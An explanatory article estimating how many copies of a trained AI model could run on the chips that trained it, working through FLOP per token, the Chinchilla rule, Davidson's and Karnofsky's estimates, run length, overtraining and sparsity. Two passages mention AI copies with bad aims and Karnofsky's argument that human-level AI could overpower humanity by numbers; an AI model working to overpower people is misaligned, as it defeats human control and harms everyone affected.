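# How many copies of a trained AI model could run on the computing power used to train it

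## What it means to run many copies of one trained model

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its day, takes far more computing power than running a single copy of it. A developer such as OpenAI or xAI uses tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months to train one model. When training ends, the same chips could run many copies of the model at once, each working on its own task. Estimates of how many range from under a hundred thousand to hundreds of millions or more, and forecasts about AI research, economic growth and human control of AI rely on these estimates. Some of the spread comes from disagreement about models and chips, but a good deal of it comes from authors using "copies" to mean different things.

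### Training a model and running it

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for doing arithmetic with them. The highest parameter count recorded by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, was 1.6 trillion, according to Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems*. The model handles text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. To write one token, the chips use the parameters to process the text so far, layer by layer, and compute a score for every possible next token. This computation is called a forward pass. The program then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

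Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these a chip does each second. Large totals are written in powers of ten, so 5e26 FLOP means 5 followed by 26 zeros. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates that a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, roughly one multiplication and one addition. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion FLOP to write a token. In many recent models, called sparse models, each token uses only a fraction of the parameters, so the FLOP per token depends on the number of these active parameters.

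Training uses the same forward pass to predict the next token of an existing text, then a backward pass to work out how to adjust each parameter to improve that prediction. Together, the two passes take about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, only three times as much as generating a token. Training takes so much computation because the developer repeats this over trillions of tokens.

From here on, training compute means the total FLOP of a model's final training run. It excludes experiments and failed runs, which can make a large difference. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 but probably used more to develop it when experiments are included.

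Running a trained model is called inference. Villalobos and Atkinson distinguish the compute used by one inference, which is tiny compared with that used in training, from the compute used by all the inferences over a model's life, which often exceeds the training compute. A company with many customers can easily use more compute answering them than it used to train the model.

Once a model is trained, copying its weights costs almost nothing. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Epoch AI calls this property "train once, deploy many" and contrasts it with people, who must each be educated separately. A developer can therefore justify spending far more to train one model than anyone could to train one person. Some strong claims about economic growth also rest on this property.

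To produce tokens, a model's weights have to be loaded into the fast memory of some chips, and those chips have to do the arithmetic anew for every token. Epoch roughly estimates that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, the type of chip most developers use, while running each instance takes a few dozen.

The instance in Epoch's comparison is one set of weights loaded onto one group of chips, and such a group normally serves many users at the same time, writing a few tokens for each in turn. Most estimates count those parallel streams. If each copy needed 36 GPUs to itself, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could run fewer than 3,000 copies, and most published figures would be far too high. From here on, a copy is one running instance of a trained model that produces tokens at a stated speed, whether or not it shares its chips and loaded weights with others.

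### Three quantities that go by the same name

The number of copies depends on how fast each one runs, because the chips can produce only a limited number of tokens per second, which the operator can divide among many slow copies or a few fast ones. *Counting AGIs*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, opens with a quoted estimate for GPT-4 in which about 300,000 copies run in parallel, each writing 10 words per second. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, describes a leading company running about a million copies of a superintelligent AI in late 2027. Each of those copies writes 500 words per second, which the forecasters treat as 50 times human thinking speed. The company therefore runs about three times as many copies as in the GPT-4 estimate, but they write well over a hundred times as many words in total.

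The amount of work that copies of a model do depends on how many run at once and for how long. Ten copies running for a year do the same amount of work as 120 copies running for a month, which is ten copy-years. A fixed quantity of compute, such as the FLOP used in a training run, is enough for a fixed number of copy-years at a given speed, and the owner can use them quickly or slowly. A stock of chips sets how many copies can run at once, and the total number of copy-years grows for as long as the chips stay on.

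Neither number measures how many people's work the copies would do. The unit for that is the human-equivalent worker, the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day on tasks the AI can do. The conversion depends on how many tokens the AI uses on a job that takes a person a day, which has little to do with how fast a copy writes.

An example with a small hypothetical company shows how much the three can differ. The company trains a model for 90 days on 1,000 chips. Each chip can then produce 200 tokens per second in total, so the company has 200,000 tokens per second to divide among copies. The table gives the results for two copy speeds and two guesses about how many tokens a day's work takes.

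| Speed of each copy | Tokens for one person's working day | Copies at the same moment | Copy-years in 90 days | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens per second | 100,000 | 20,000 | about 4,900 | about 173,000 |
| 100 tokens per second | 100,000 | 2,000 | about 490 | about 173,000 |
| 10 tokens per second | 5 million | 20,000 | about 4,900 | about 3,500 |

All three rows describe the same chips and model. Making each copy ten times faster cuts the number of copies tenfold but does not change the total work done. On real hardware the total would fall somewhat, because chips are less efficient when they serve fewer streams at higher speed. Raising the number of tokens needed for a day's work does not change the number of copies, but it shrinks the workforce by a factor of fifty. Reading "20,000 copies" as "20,000 workers" would therefore underestimate the workforce almost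 ninefold in the top row and overestimate it almost sixfold in the bottom row.

Published estimates can be misread in the same way. An October 2026 Epoch AI report, listed on the institute's *Economic impact of AI* page, estimates that the memory chips due to ship through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on a frontier model, or billions on efficient open models. An agent here is a copy that carries out a task over many steps. Epoch AI said in its newsletter that the buildout could support more agents than the United States has workers. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but a running agent may do more or less than a person's work in a day. The estimate also covers chips from the whole industry, not the cluster behind any one model.

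Even when analysts agree to measure compute in workers, their estimates can depend mostly on how they convert one into the other. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* includes a calculation in which a human brain needs 1e15 FLOP/s. If that is right, the compute under discussion matches only about 100,000 people, far fewer than Epoch's own method gives. Epoch adds that its larger number does not mean that many people are about to lose their jobs, since current systems cannot do many of the tasks people do, however much compute they get.

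### Why people want the number

On the day the invented company finishes training its model, it owns enough chips to run 20,000 copies but is running almost none. This gap is the deployment overhang: when a new model is finished, the computing power already in place could run far more AI labor than it is running. *Counting AGIs* opens with a passage by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that describes something close to this. He wrote that the resources that trained a powerful model "can be repurposed to run millions of instances of it."

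The idea matters most to people who expect AI to take over AI research. If a company can put a very large number of automated researchers to work within weeks of finishing a model, the next model may come much sooner, and AI 2027 made its count to estimate this speedup. Economists care because a labor force that grows as fast as factories can make chips would behave differently from one that grows through births and schooling. The estimate also bears on the balance of power between humans and AI. A million copies of a system with bad aims or bad judgment would be a more serious problem than a few, especially since they share the same weights and would tend to share the same faults. If the copies arrived suddenly, people would have little time to find those faults.

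The chips may not be free at that moment. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes training, experiments and serving customers as competing uses of the same hardware, and includes an estimate that inference takes 44% of OpenAI's compute. The overhang may therefore be much smaller in practice than on paper.

### The steps of the estimate

Getting from a training run to a number of workers takes five steps, each of which uses the result of the one before.

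1. Divide the training compute by the FLOP needed to produce one token. The result, the training-to-inference ratio, is the number of tokens that the same compute could generate.
2. Adjust for the design of the model. Developers can overtrain a model, which means training a smaller one on more data than would be best if only training cost mattered, so that it is cheaper to run. They can use distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or make the model sparse so that few parameters are active for each token. All of these tend to raise the number of copies.
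3. Replace theoretical FLOP with the cost of serving on real chips. No workload reaches a chip's peak speed, and the share of the peak that it does reach is its utilization. Memory often limits a chip before arithmetic does.
4. Decide how much compute to count. It could be the cluster that trained the model, all of the developer's chips, or the world's. Since these include many types of chip, analysts state the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity. On Epoch's figures the data center that Amazon and Anthropic run at New Carlisle comes to roughly 700,000 of them.
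5. Convert the tokens into human-equivalent workers.

Steps 1 to 4 give the number of copies running at once:

copies = (peak FLOP/s of the chips × utilization) ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second for each copy)

The formula multiplies and divides its quantities, so errors in them can compound. An estimate that is off by a factor of three at each of the five steps, always in the same direction, will be off by a factor of 243 overall.

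### The reference run

The reference run is the single worked example for all five steps. It is an illustrative training run that uses 5e26 FLOP over 90 days, so its chips have to deliver an average of about 6.4e19 FLOP/s.

The training run is the size of the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training compute at about 5e26 FLOP, some 24 times the 2.1e25 its table lists for GPT-4. In a separate calculation, Epoch puts the chip time at 246 million H100-hours and the cost at $490 million. Spread over 90 days, that is about 114,000 H100s running continuously. Dividing the FLOP by the chip time gives roughly 5.6e14 FLOP/s per chip, a little over half of the H100's peak of about 1e15 for the number format common in training. This utilization is plausible but not measured, since Epoch based both the FLOP and chip-time estimates largely on public statements from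 xAI, which it describes as often vague.

Larger runs have probably happened since. In September 2026, Epoch's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and Epoch does not appear to have published a higher estimate for any later model. But according to the same summary, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend had continued, the largest run of autumn 2026 would be several times the size of Grok 4's. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI said Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs. The GPU count alone does not show whether Astra passed 5e26 FLOP, because the total also depends on the type of chip and the length of the run.

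Only the size of the reference run comes from Grok 4. The run's 90-day length is a round figure, and the parameter count and speed per copy are assumptions about a hypothetical model, not claims about Grok 4.

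## How to get from training compute to a number of copies

The first step of the estimate divides training compute by the FLOP needed to write one token. At about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token in training and 2 for each token written, a model with N active parameters and D training tokens costs 6 × N × D FLOP to train and 2 × N FLOP for every token it writes. The size of the model cancels out of the division:

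training-to-inference ratio = (6 × N × D) ÷ (2 × N) = 3 × D

The compute used for a training run is therefore enough to generate three tokens for every token in the training data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the same compute could have generated about 900 billion. Villalobos and Atkinson get nearly the same result by dividing GPT-3's training compute, 3e23 FLOP, by the 3e11 FLOP it needs to generate each token, which gives a trillion tokens.

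A widely used model could process trillions of tokens within weeks. In a footnote, Villalobos and Atkinson imagine 300 million users who each send a model one request of 1,000 tokens a day, or about 110 trillion tokens a year. They put the ideal amount of training data for a model of GPT-3's size at 3.5 trillion tokens, which means the compute used to train it could process 10.5 trillion tokens. The users would go through that in five weeks. Spread evenly over the day, their requests come to about 3.5 million tokens per second, which 350,000 copies could handle at 10 tokens per second each.

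### From a total to a number at one moment

The ratio is a total, and the chips can only produce it over time. If a training run lasted 90 days, the same chips working at the same rate would need another 90 days to generate all the tokens in the ratio. Dividing the ratio by the length of the run gives the number of tokens the chips can write each second, and dividing that by the speed of each copy gives the number of copies:

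copies = (3 × D) ÷ (run length in seconds × tokens per second for each copy)

The size of the model does not appear in this formula. Suppose two developers each train a model on 10 trillion tokens in 90 days, and one model is ten times larger than the other. The developer of the larger model needs ten times as many chips to finish on time. But generating each token with that model also takes ten times as much computation, so the extra chips don't allow more copies. Both developers can run about 390,000 copies at 10 tokens per second.

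The formula assumes that chips do useful arithmetic at the same rate when they write text as when they train. If they run at half their peak speed in training and a quarter in writing, the number of copies halves. The formula also assumes that the whole training run went into predicting existing text. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at tasks, does not follow the 6-to-2 ratio. Finally, each token a copy reads takes roughly as much arithmetic as a token it writes, so a copy that reads a lot uses more of the total computing power than its output suggests.

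### The Chinchilla rule

The formula requires the number of training tokens, which developers of frontier models often keep secret. Outsiders more often have an estimate of the total training compute, based on the number of chips and the length of the run. To estimate the token count from that, they need a rule for how the developer split the compute between a bigger model and more text.

The usual rule comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, to find which model size has the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

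They estimated this in three ways. In one, they trained models of each size for several different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed nine levels of compute and varied the size of the model within each. The loss fell and then rose again as the models got larger, so each level had a best size. Finally, they fitted one equation to the results of all the runs:

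L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model gains parameters, and the third shrinks as it trains on more tokens. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. Finding the lowest L for a fixed value of 6 × N × D gives the best combination of model size and number of training tokens.

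All three methods led to nearly the same advice, which is to increase parameters and tokens in about equal proportion as compute grows. The best number of tokens grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.50 (its square root), 0.51 or 0.54, depending on the method.

Following earlier advice would have led to far fewer copies. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. The ratio is three times the number of tokens, so it would have grown only 1.8 times, compared with about 3.2 times under the newer rule. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to Kaplan's group measuring loss in the middle of long runs, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

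To test their prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an existing model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The ratio of training compute to the compute needed to generate one token is about 0.9 trillion tokens for Gopher and 4.2 trillion for Chinchilla, so roughly the same training compute could run almost five times as many copies of Chinchilla.

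Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and this became the rule of thumb. With D equal to 20 × N, and C standing for training compute, the formulas become

C = 6 × N × 20 × N = 120 × N²

N = √(C ÷ 120)

ratio = 3 × 20 × N = √(30 × C)

An analyst who knows only the training compute can now estimate everything else.

Several researchers later questioned the rule because its confidence intervals were wide and the three methods did not fully agree. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) also found that the parameter counts Hoffmann and colleagues reported differed by up to 15.2% from the counts implied by the dimensions of their models. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter. It fell by between 0.6 and 1.2 tokens per parameter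 for each tenfold increase in compute, but the uncertainty was too large for them to draw firm conclusions from this trend.

They also distorted the parameter counts to see whether the best ratio would stay constant across levels of compute. Multiplying every count by the same number raised or lowered the ratio but kept it constant. Adding the same number to every count, or stretching the gap between small and large models, made the ratio change with compute. Errors of the last two kinds would matter for frontier models, because the reference run uses about 850 times as much compute as Chinchilla did, and the models in the original experiments were even smaller than Chinchilla.

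Even so, the number of copies is not very sensitive to the rule. With k tokens per parameter instead of 20, the ratio is √(1.5 × k × C), which grows only with the square root of k. If the steepest drift that Schaeffer and colleagues measured continued up to the reference run, k would fall from 20 to about 16, and the number of copies would fall by about 10%. If the true k were 10 or 40, the number of copies would change by a factor of 1.4.

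Whether developers follow the rule makes a bigger difference. The rule minimizes the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, but a developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model that takes less computing power to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 training tokens per parameter.

### Why copies grow more slowly than compute

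Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundred times more training compute allows only ten times as many copies, provided the training run takes the same time. The developer has a hundred times as much computing power available after training, but the model is ten times larger, so each token takes ten times as much computation to generate.

Villalobos and Atkinson found a simpler rule of thumb for language models published since 2012. The compute needed for one inference is usually close to the square root of the training compute, C. If that is right, the ratio is also about √C. The Chinchilla formula grows with C in the same way, but its result is about 5.5 times larger because it uses √(30 × C). For the reference run, the simpler rule gives a ratio of about 22 trillion tokens, compared with about 122 trillion from the Chinchilla formula.

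The Chinchilla formula is a better guide for models trained the way it assumes. The simpler rule summarizes many models, including ones that Hoffmann and colleagues would have considered badly undertrained, such as GPT-3, which had fewer than two training tokens per parameter. Villalobos and Atkinson describe the variation around their rule as significant, and their chart covers so many powers of ten that a model could be off by a factor of five and still look close to the line. The rule is useful for catching estimates that are wrong by a factor of a thousand.

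### Davidson's estimate for GPT-4

The figure of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 comes from Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He gave the arithmetic in a footnote to *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence about how quickly AI might go from matching human experts to far surpassing them.

Davidson started from an outside estimate that GPT-4 took about 3e25 FLOP to train. He assumed that training lasted four months, which implies that the chips delivered about 3e18 FLOP/s. OpenAI had not published the size of the model, so he used the Chinchilla rule, which gives √(3e25 ÷ 120) = 5e11, or 500 billion, parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter, each token takes 1e12 FLOP, so the chips could process 3e18 ÷ 1e12 = 3 million tokens per second. If each task runs at 10 tokens per second, the chips could run about 300,000 tasks at once.

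He chose 10 tokens per second because he was interested in a future model for which each forward pass is worth a tenth of a second of an expert's thinking. Ten tokens are about seven or eight words, so his estimate is a little too high when stated as copies writing 10 words per second. At that speed, the same chips could run about 225,000 copies.

Davidson also pointed out that the chips did not have enough memory for 300,000 separate sets of weights, but did not need it, since many tasks can share one set. His number is how many streams of text the processors could handle, assuming memory is not the limit.

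More recent figures give almost the same answer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1e25 FLOP, about a third less than Davidson assumed. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the original run at 90 to 100 days, which is also less than Davidson's four months. Using less compute in the Chinchilla formula lowers the number of copies, but a shorter training run raises it, and the two changes nearly cancel. The result is between 290,000 and 320,000 copies. This agreement isn't evidence that GPT-4 had the size the Chinchilla rule predicts, since both calculations assume it.

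For later models, Davidson assumed that each generation would have ten times the parameters of the one before and train on ten times the data. The table shows what this implies if each run still takes four months. He also published the rough numbers of tasks, and the other values follow from the formulas above.

| Model in Davidson's scenario | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per token | Copies at 10 tokens per second |
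|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5e11 | 1e13 | 3e25 | 1e12 | about 300,000 |
| GPT-5 | 5e12 | 1e14 | 3e27 | 1e13 | about 3 million |
| GPT-6 | 5e13 | 1e15 | 3e29 | 1e14 | about 30 million |

Each row has a hundred times the training compute of the row above it and ten times the copies. Real models have not followed this pattern. The GPT-5 in the table needs six times the compute of Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. Under these assumptions, any hundredfold increase in compute still gives ten times the copies, whatever the model is called. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes a little under three years.

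### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had published a much larger number in 2022. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity through numbers alone. He wrote that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

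His calculation doesn't use tokens. He assumed that training the model would take 1e30 FLOP and that each running copy would need 1e14 FLOP/s. Dividing the first by the second gives 1e16 seconds of running time. A year has about 3.2e7 seconds, so the training compute could run roughly 300 million copies for a year.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took, which Karnofsky did not specify. If training took a year, the chips could run about 300 million copies at once. If it took 100 days, the developer must have had enough chips to deliver 1e30 FLOP in that time, and those chips could run about 1.2 billion copies at once (1e16 copy-seconds ÷ 8.64e6 seconds). In 100 days, those copies would run for a total of about 300 million copy-years, and they could continue at the same rate for as long as the chips stayed on.

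Karnofsky took both inputs from Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report, which estimates how much compute it would take to train and run an AI that transforms the economy. He adjusted them to fit a scenario in which this happens early, around 2036. His 1e14 FLOP/s for running a copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. His 1e30 FLOP for training is about ten times what she expected to be available in 2036, and is at about the 30th percentile of one of her estimates of what training would need. He added that her central assumptions would give an even higher number of copies. Those assumptions make each copy take about ten times as much compute to run, so this is true only if they raise the training compute more than tenfold.

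The Chinchilla formula gives far fewer copies for the same training compute. A dense model trained with 1e30 FLOP would have about 90 trillion parameters and need 1.8e14 FLOP per token. At Karnofsky's 1e14 FLOP/s, a copy could write about one token every two seconds. At 10 tokens per second, the chips from a 100-day run could support about 63 million copies, about one eighteenth of the 1.2 billion. To run 1.2 billion copies of a language model, the developer would need a much smaller model than the Chinchilla rule suggests, or each token would have to be worth much more than in Davidson's scenario.

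Karnofsky presented the calculation as a simplified example in 2022, when there was little evidence about how such a system would work. His figure is best read as the result of two assumptions about compute. A reader with good reason to change either value can scale the figure up or down in proportion.

### The reference run as a dense model

The reference run uses 5e26 FLOP over 90 days. The simplest assumption is that the model is dense, meaning it uses all of its parameters for every token, and that the developer followed the Chinchilla rule.

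A model trained with 5e26 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter has about 2 trillion parameters (the square root of 5e26 ÷ 120). It trains on about 41 trillion tokens, and writing one token takes about 4.1e12 FLOP. The training-to-inference ratio is three times the number of training tokens, or about 1.2e14.

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. Dividing 1.2e14 tokens by this shows that the chips can write about 16 million tokens per second. At 10 tokens per second for each copy, they can run 1.6 million copies. At 100 tokens per second, they can run 160,000.

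The total output over 90 days equals about 390,000 copy-years, with each copy generating 10 tokens per second. To produce that much, each of the reference run's 114,000 H100s would have to generate about 140 tokens per second, which requires them to be as efficient at generating text as they were at training.

The result, 1.6 million copies, is about five times the number for GPT-4, from roughly 24 times the compute. It is probably wrong for any model a company would build at this scale, because the model in this calculation has more parameters than the largest in Epoch AI's records and uses all of them for every token. The estimate is a starting value that needs correcting for how developers design models and how chips behave.

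### What a longer or shorter run does to the number

The number of copies also depends on the length of the training run. A developer could use 5e26 FLOP to train the same model in a month on a large cluster or in nine months on a smaller one, but the larger cluster could run more copies. The table shows the reference run at four lengths, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Length of the run | H100s needed | Tokens per second after training | Copies at 10 tokens per second | Copy-years from the same compute |
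|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | about 340,000 | 47 million | 4.7 million | 390,000 |
| 90 days | about 114,000 | 16 million | 1.6 million | 390,000 |
| 165 days | about 62,000 | 8.6 million | 860,000 | 390,000 |
| 270 days | about 38,000 | 5.3 million | 530,000 | 390,000 |

The number of copies changes ninefold between the first and last rows, while the copy-years stay the same. Training compute alone is therefore enough to work out the copy-years but not the number of copies.

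Training an old model on new chips greatly increases the number of copies those chips could run. Lee calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center could complete 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month. A developer using the whole site could therefore train such a model in about 32 hours. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same chips could then run about 22 million copies of it at 10 tokens per second, about 70 times Davidson's figure.

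Developers usually take much longer than a day and a half to train their best models, because they would rather use extra chips to train a larger one. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run*, an Epoch researcher says that recent large runs often take up to 90 days and gives Meta's Llama 3 as an example. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. Ninety days is therefore reasonable for the reference run but toward the short end for a frontier model. A 165-day run with the same total compute would use fewer chips, which could run a little over half as many copies.

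Runs have also been getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time for 38 frontier language models, some of it estimated, had grown by about 40% a year since 2020. The researcher's comment on LessWrong gives a slower rate of about 30% a year for a wider set of notable models over the last decade.

This cannot continue for long because chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer who waits before starting gets more out of each dollar, but waiting too long leaves no time to train. Suppose the compute a developer can get for a fixed budget, adjusted for better methods, grows at a continuous rate g. The total adjusted compute of a run that starts at time t and must finish by a deadline T is then proportional to e^(g × t) × (T − t). This is largest when the length of the run, T − t, equals 1 ÷ g.

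Epoch estimates that each year training methods become three times more efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much compute per dollar. Together these make g about 1.4 per year, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, frontier runs would reach this length in about May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029. The calculation assumes that progress is smooth, and a developer that can add new chips during a run has less reason to delay starting.

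Longer training runs have slowed the growth in the number of copies. Epoch AI attributes the fivefold annual growth in training compute to more chips, better chips and longer runs. Under the Chinchilla rule, that growth would multiply the number of copies by about 2.2 each year if run length stayed the same. With runs lasting 1.4 times as long each year, the number of copies grows by a factor of only about 1.6.

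If run lengths stop growing around 2027, the number of copies could grow faster even while training compute grows more slowly. Without longer runs, compute would grow about 3.6 times a year, and the number of copies at the end of each run would grow by the square root of that, or about 1.9 times a year. If a developer bought enough extra chips to keep training compute growing fivefold a year, the number of copies would grow 2.2 times a year.

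## How overtraining, distillation and sparsity change the number

A company with many customers has good reason to build a model that is cheaper to run than the reference run's dense model of about 2 trillion parameters. It can do this with overtraining, sparsity or distillation, though the result is usually somewhat less capable.

All three act on the number of copies through one quantity, the active parameters N. With C standing for training compute, the formula is:

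training-to-inference ratio = C ÷ (2 × N)

This holds however the developer spent C. The earlier result, three tokens written for every token of training data, is the special case where all of C went into pretraining, the stage where a model learns to predict existing text.

### Overtraining

At a fixed training compute, the number of copies grows with the square root of the number of training tokens per parameter. If the reference run used four times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, it would train a 1-trillion-parameter model on 82 trillion tokens, and its chips could run 3.2 million copies instead of 1.6 million.

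The smaller model would also be worse, because the Chinchilla rule already gives the best model for that much training compute. Developers therefore tend to ask how much extra training would let a smaller model match a larger one. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated from the Chinchilla loss equation that a developer could cut the compute per token about fivefold by using about 16 times as much training compute. Beyond that point, they considered the savings too small for the extra training required.

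In theory this is a large gain, but it needs a huge amount of text. If the model is five times smaller and training takes 16 times the compute, the number of training tokens has to rise about 80 times. A replacement for Chinchilla would have 14 billion parameters and need roughly 110 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Villalobos and Atkinson also describe a more extreme trade, in which training takes 100 times more compute and running the model takes ten times less per token. For Chinchilla, that would require 1.4 quadrillion training tokens. A developer would probably run out of good text long before reaching either total.

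*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) shows that the model size that minimises total compute, for training and use together, depends on demand. If a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects users to process 10 trillion tokens with it, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data. Training takes about 29% more compute, but each token users process takes less than half as much, and the total falls by 28%. For a 7-billion-parameter model with only 100 billion tokens of demand, the best replacement has 6 billion parameters, which hardly changes the number of copies.

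These results come from extending the Chinchilla equation to amounts of data that Hoffmann's group rarely tested. Harm de Vries had suggested that a model below about 30% of the Chinchilla size could never match the performance of a Chinchilla-size model, however much text it saw. To check, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The models kept improving with more data and showed no sign of a plateau, although only the smallest went beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter.

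However, when Sardana and colleagues fitted the equation only to runs with ordinary amounts of data, it overestimated how much extra tokens helped in the long runs. Matching a larger model by overtraining therefore probably takes even more text than the calculations above suggest.

A newer argument for overtraining is that a smaller model can make more attempts at a problem with the same compute. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same compute for answering and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. In one test, two models that had used the same training compute had to give the last word of a passage. The model with 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter got around 27 attempts per problem and solved 49.9% of the problems, while the model with 455 million parameters,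 which roughly followed the Chinchilla rule, got about two attempts and solved 27.3%.

The small models also did better on the other seven tasks, but on several of them both kinds of model solved less than 2% of the problems. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the paper's recommendations for frontier-scale training are extrapolations. Scoring by the best attempt also assumes that someone can tell which attempt is right, which is easy for a program with automatic tests and hard for most office work.

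The number of copies is also a poor measure of output when a model makes repeated attempts at each problem. The same chips can run about 12 times as many copies of the 37-million-parameter model as of the larger one. But in this experiment the smaller model also used about 12 times as many copies per problem, so the operator gets better answers but does not get through more problems.

Heavy overtraining is best documented for small models. Roberts and colleagues list Meta's Llama 2 7B with 2 trillion training tokens, Google's Gemma 7B with 6 trillion and Gemma 2 9B with 8 trillion. That is roughly 290 to 890 tokens per parameter, or 14 to 44 times the Chinchilla rule. Large dense models are closer to the rule. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8e25 FLOP, which implies about 39 tokens per parameter. This is only about twice the rule and raises the number of copies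 by a factor of 1.4.

### Sparsity

In a mixture-of-experts model, part of each layer is split into many blocks, called experts. A small routing step sends each token to only a few experts, so the model can store a great deal in its parameters while using only a small share of them for each token.

Sparsity reduces the compute needed to train on a token and to generate one by the same factor, since both depend on the number of active parameters. The ratio of training compute to the compute needed to generate one token therefore stays at three times the number of pretraining tokens, whether the model is dense or sparse. But if the developer uses the savings to train on more tokens with the same total compute, the ratio rises in proportion.

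The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) has published the figures needed to show this for its V4 models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 32 trillion tokens. The table compares each model with a dense Chinchilla model that would take the same compute to pretrain.

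| | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 13 billion |
| Pretraining compute from the formula | about 9.7e24 FLOP | about 2.5e24 FLOP |
| Tokens the same compute could generate | 99 trillion | 96 trillion |
| Parameters of a dense Chinchilla model | about 284 billion | about 144 billion |
| Tokens if the model were dense | about 17 trillion | about 9 trillion |
| Gain over the dense model | about 6 times | about 11 times |

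The dense formula underestimates the number of copies that could run on DeepSeek's training compute by a factor of 6 for V4-Pro and 11 for V4-Flash. Part of the difference comes from overtraining, because DeepSeek used far more tokens than a dense model with the same training compute would have. The compute figures are approximate because they leave out everything after pretraining and the extra arithmetic that long texts require.

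The ratios for the two models are almost equal, although V4-Pro took nearly four times as much compute to pretrain as V4-Flash. If DeepSeek had trained both in the same number of days, each model's training chips could run about the same number of copies of that model. On any fixed set of chips, V4-Flash could run 3.8 times as many copies as V4-Pro.

Those extra copies are less capable. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash scores lower than V4-Pro on knowledge tests, which it attributes to V4-Flash having fewer parameters, and falls behind on the hardest multi-step tasks. V4-Flash comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning problems if it can write more tokens before answering, but this uses some of the computing power saved.

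A sparse model still needs all its parameters in memory, including those it doesn't use for a given token, so the 6-fold and 11-fold gains apply only to arithmetic.

### Distillation

Distillation increases the number of copies. The developer spends most of the compute on training a large model, the teacher, and uses its output to train a smaller one, the student, which customers then use. Because the student needs less compute per token, the teacher's training compute can run many more copies of the student than of the teacher. It can also run many more copies of the student than the student's own training compute could.

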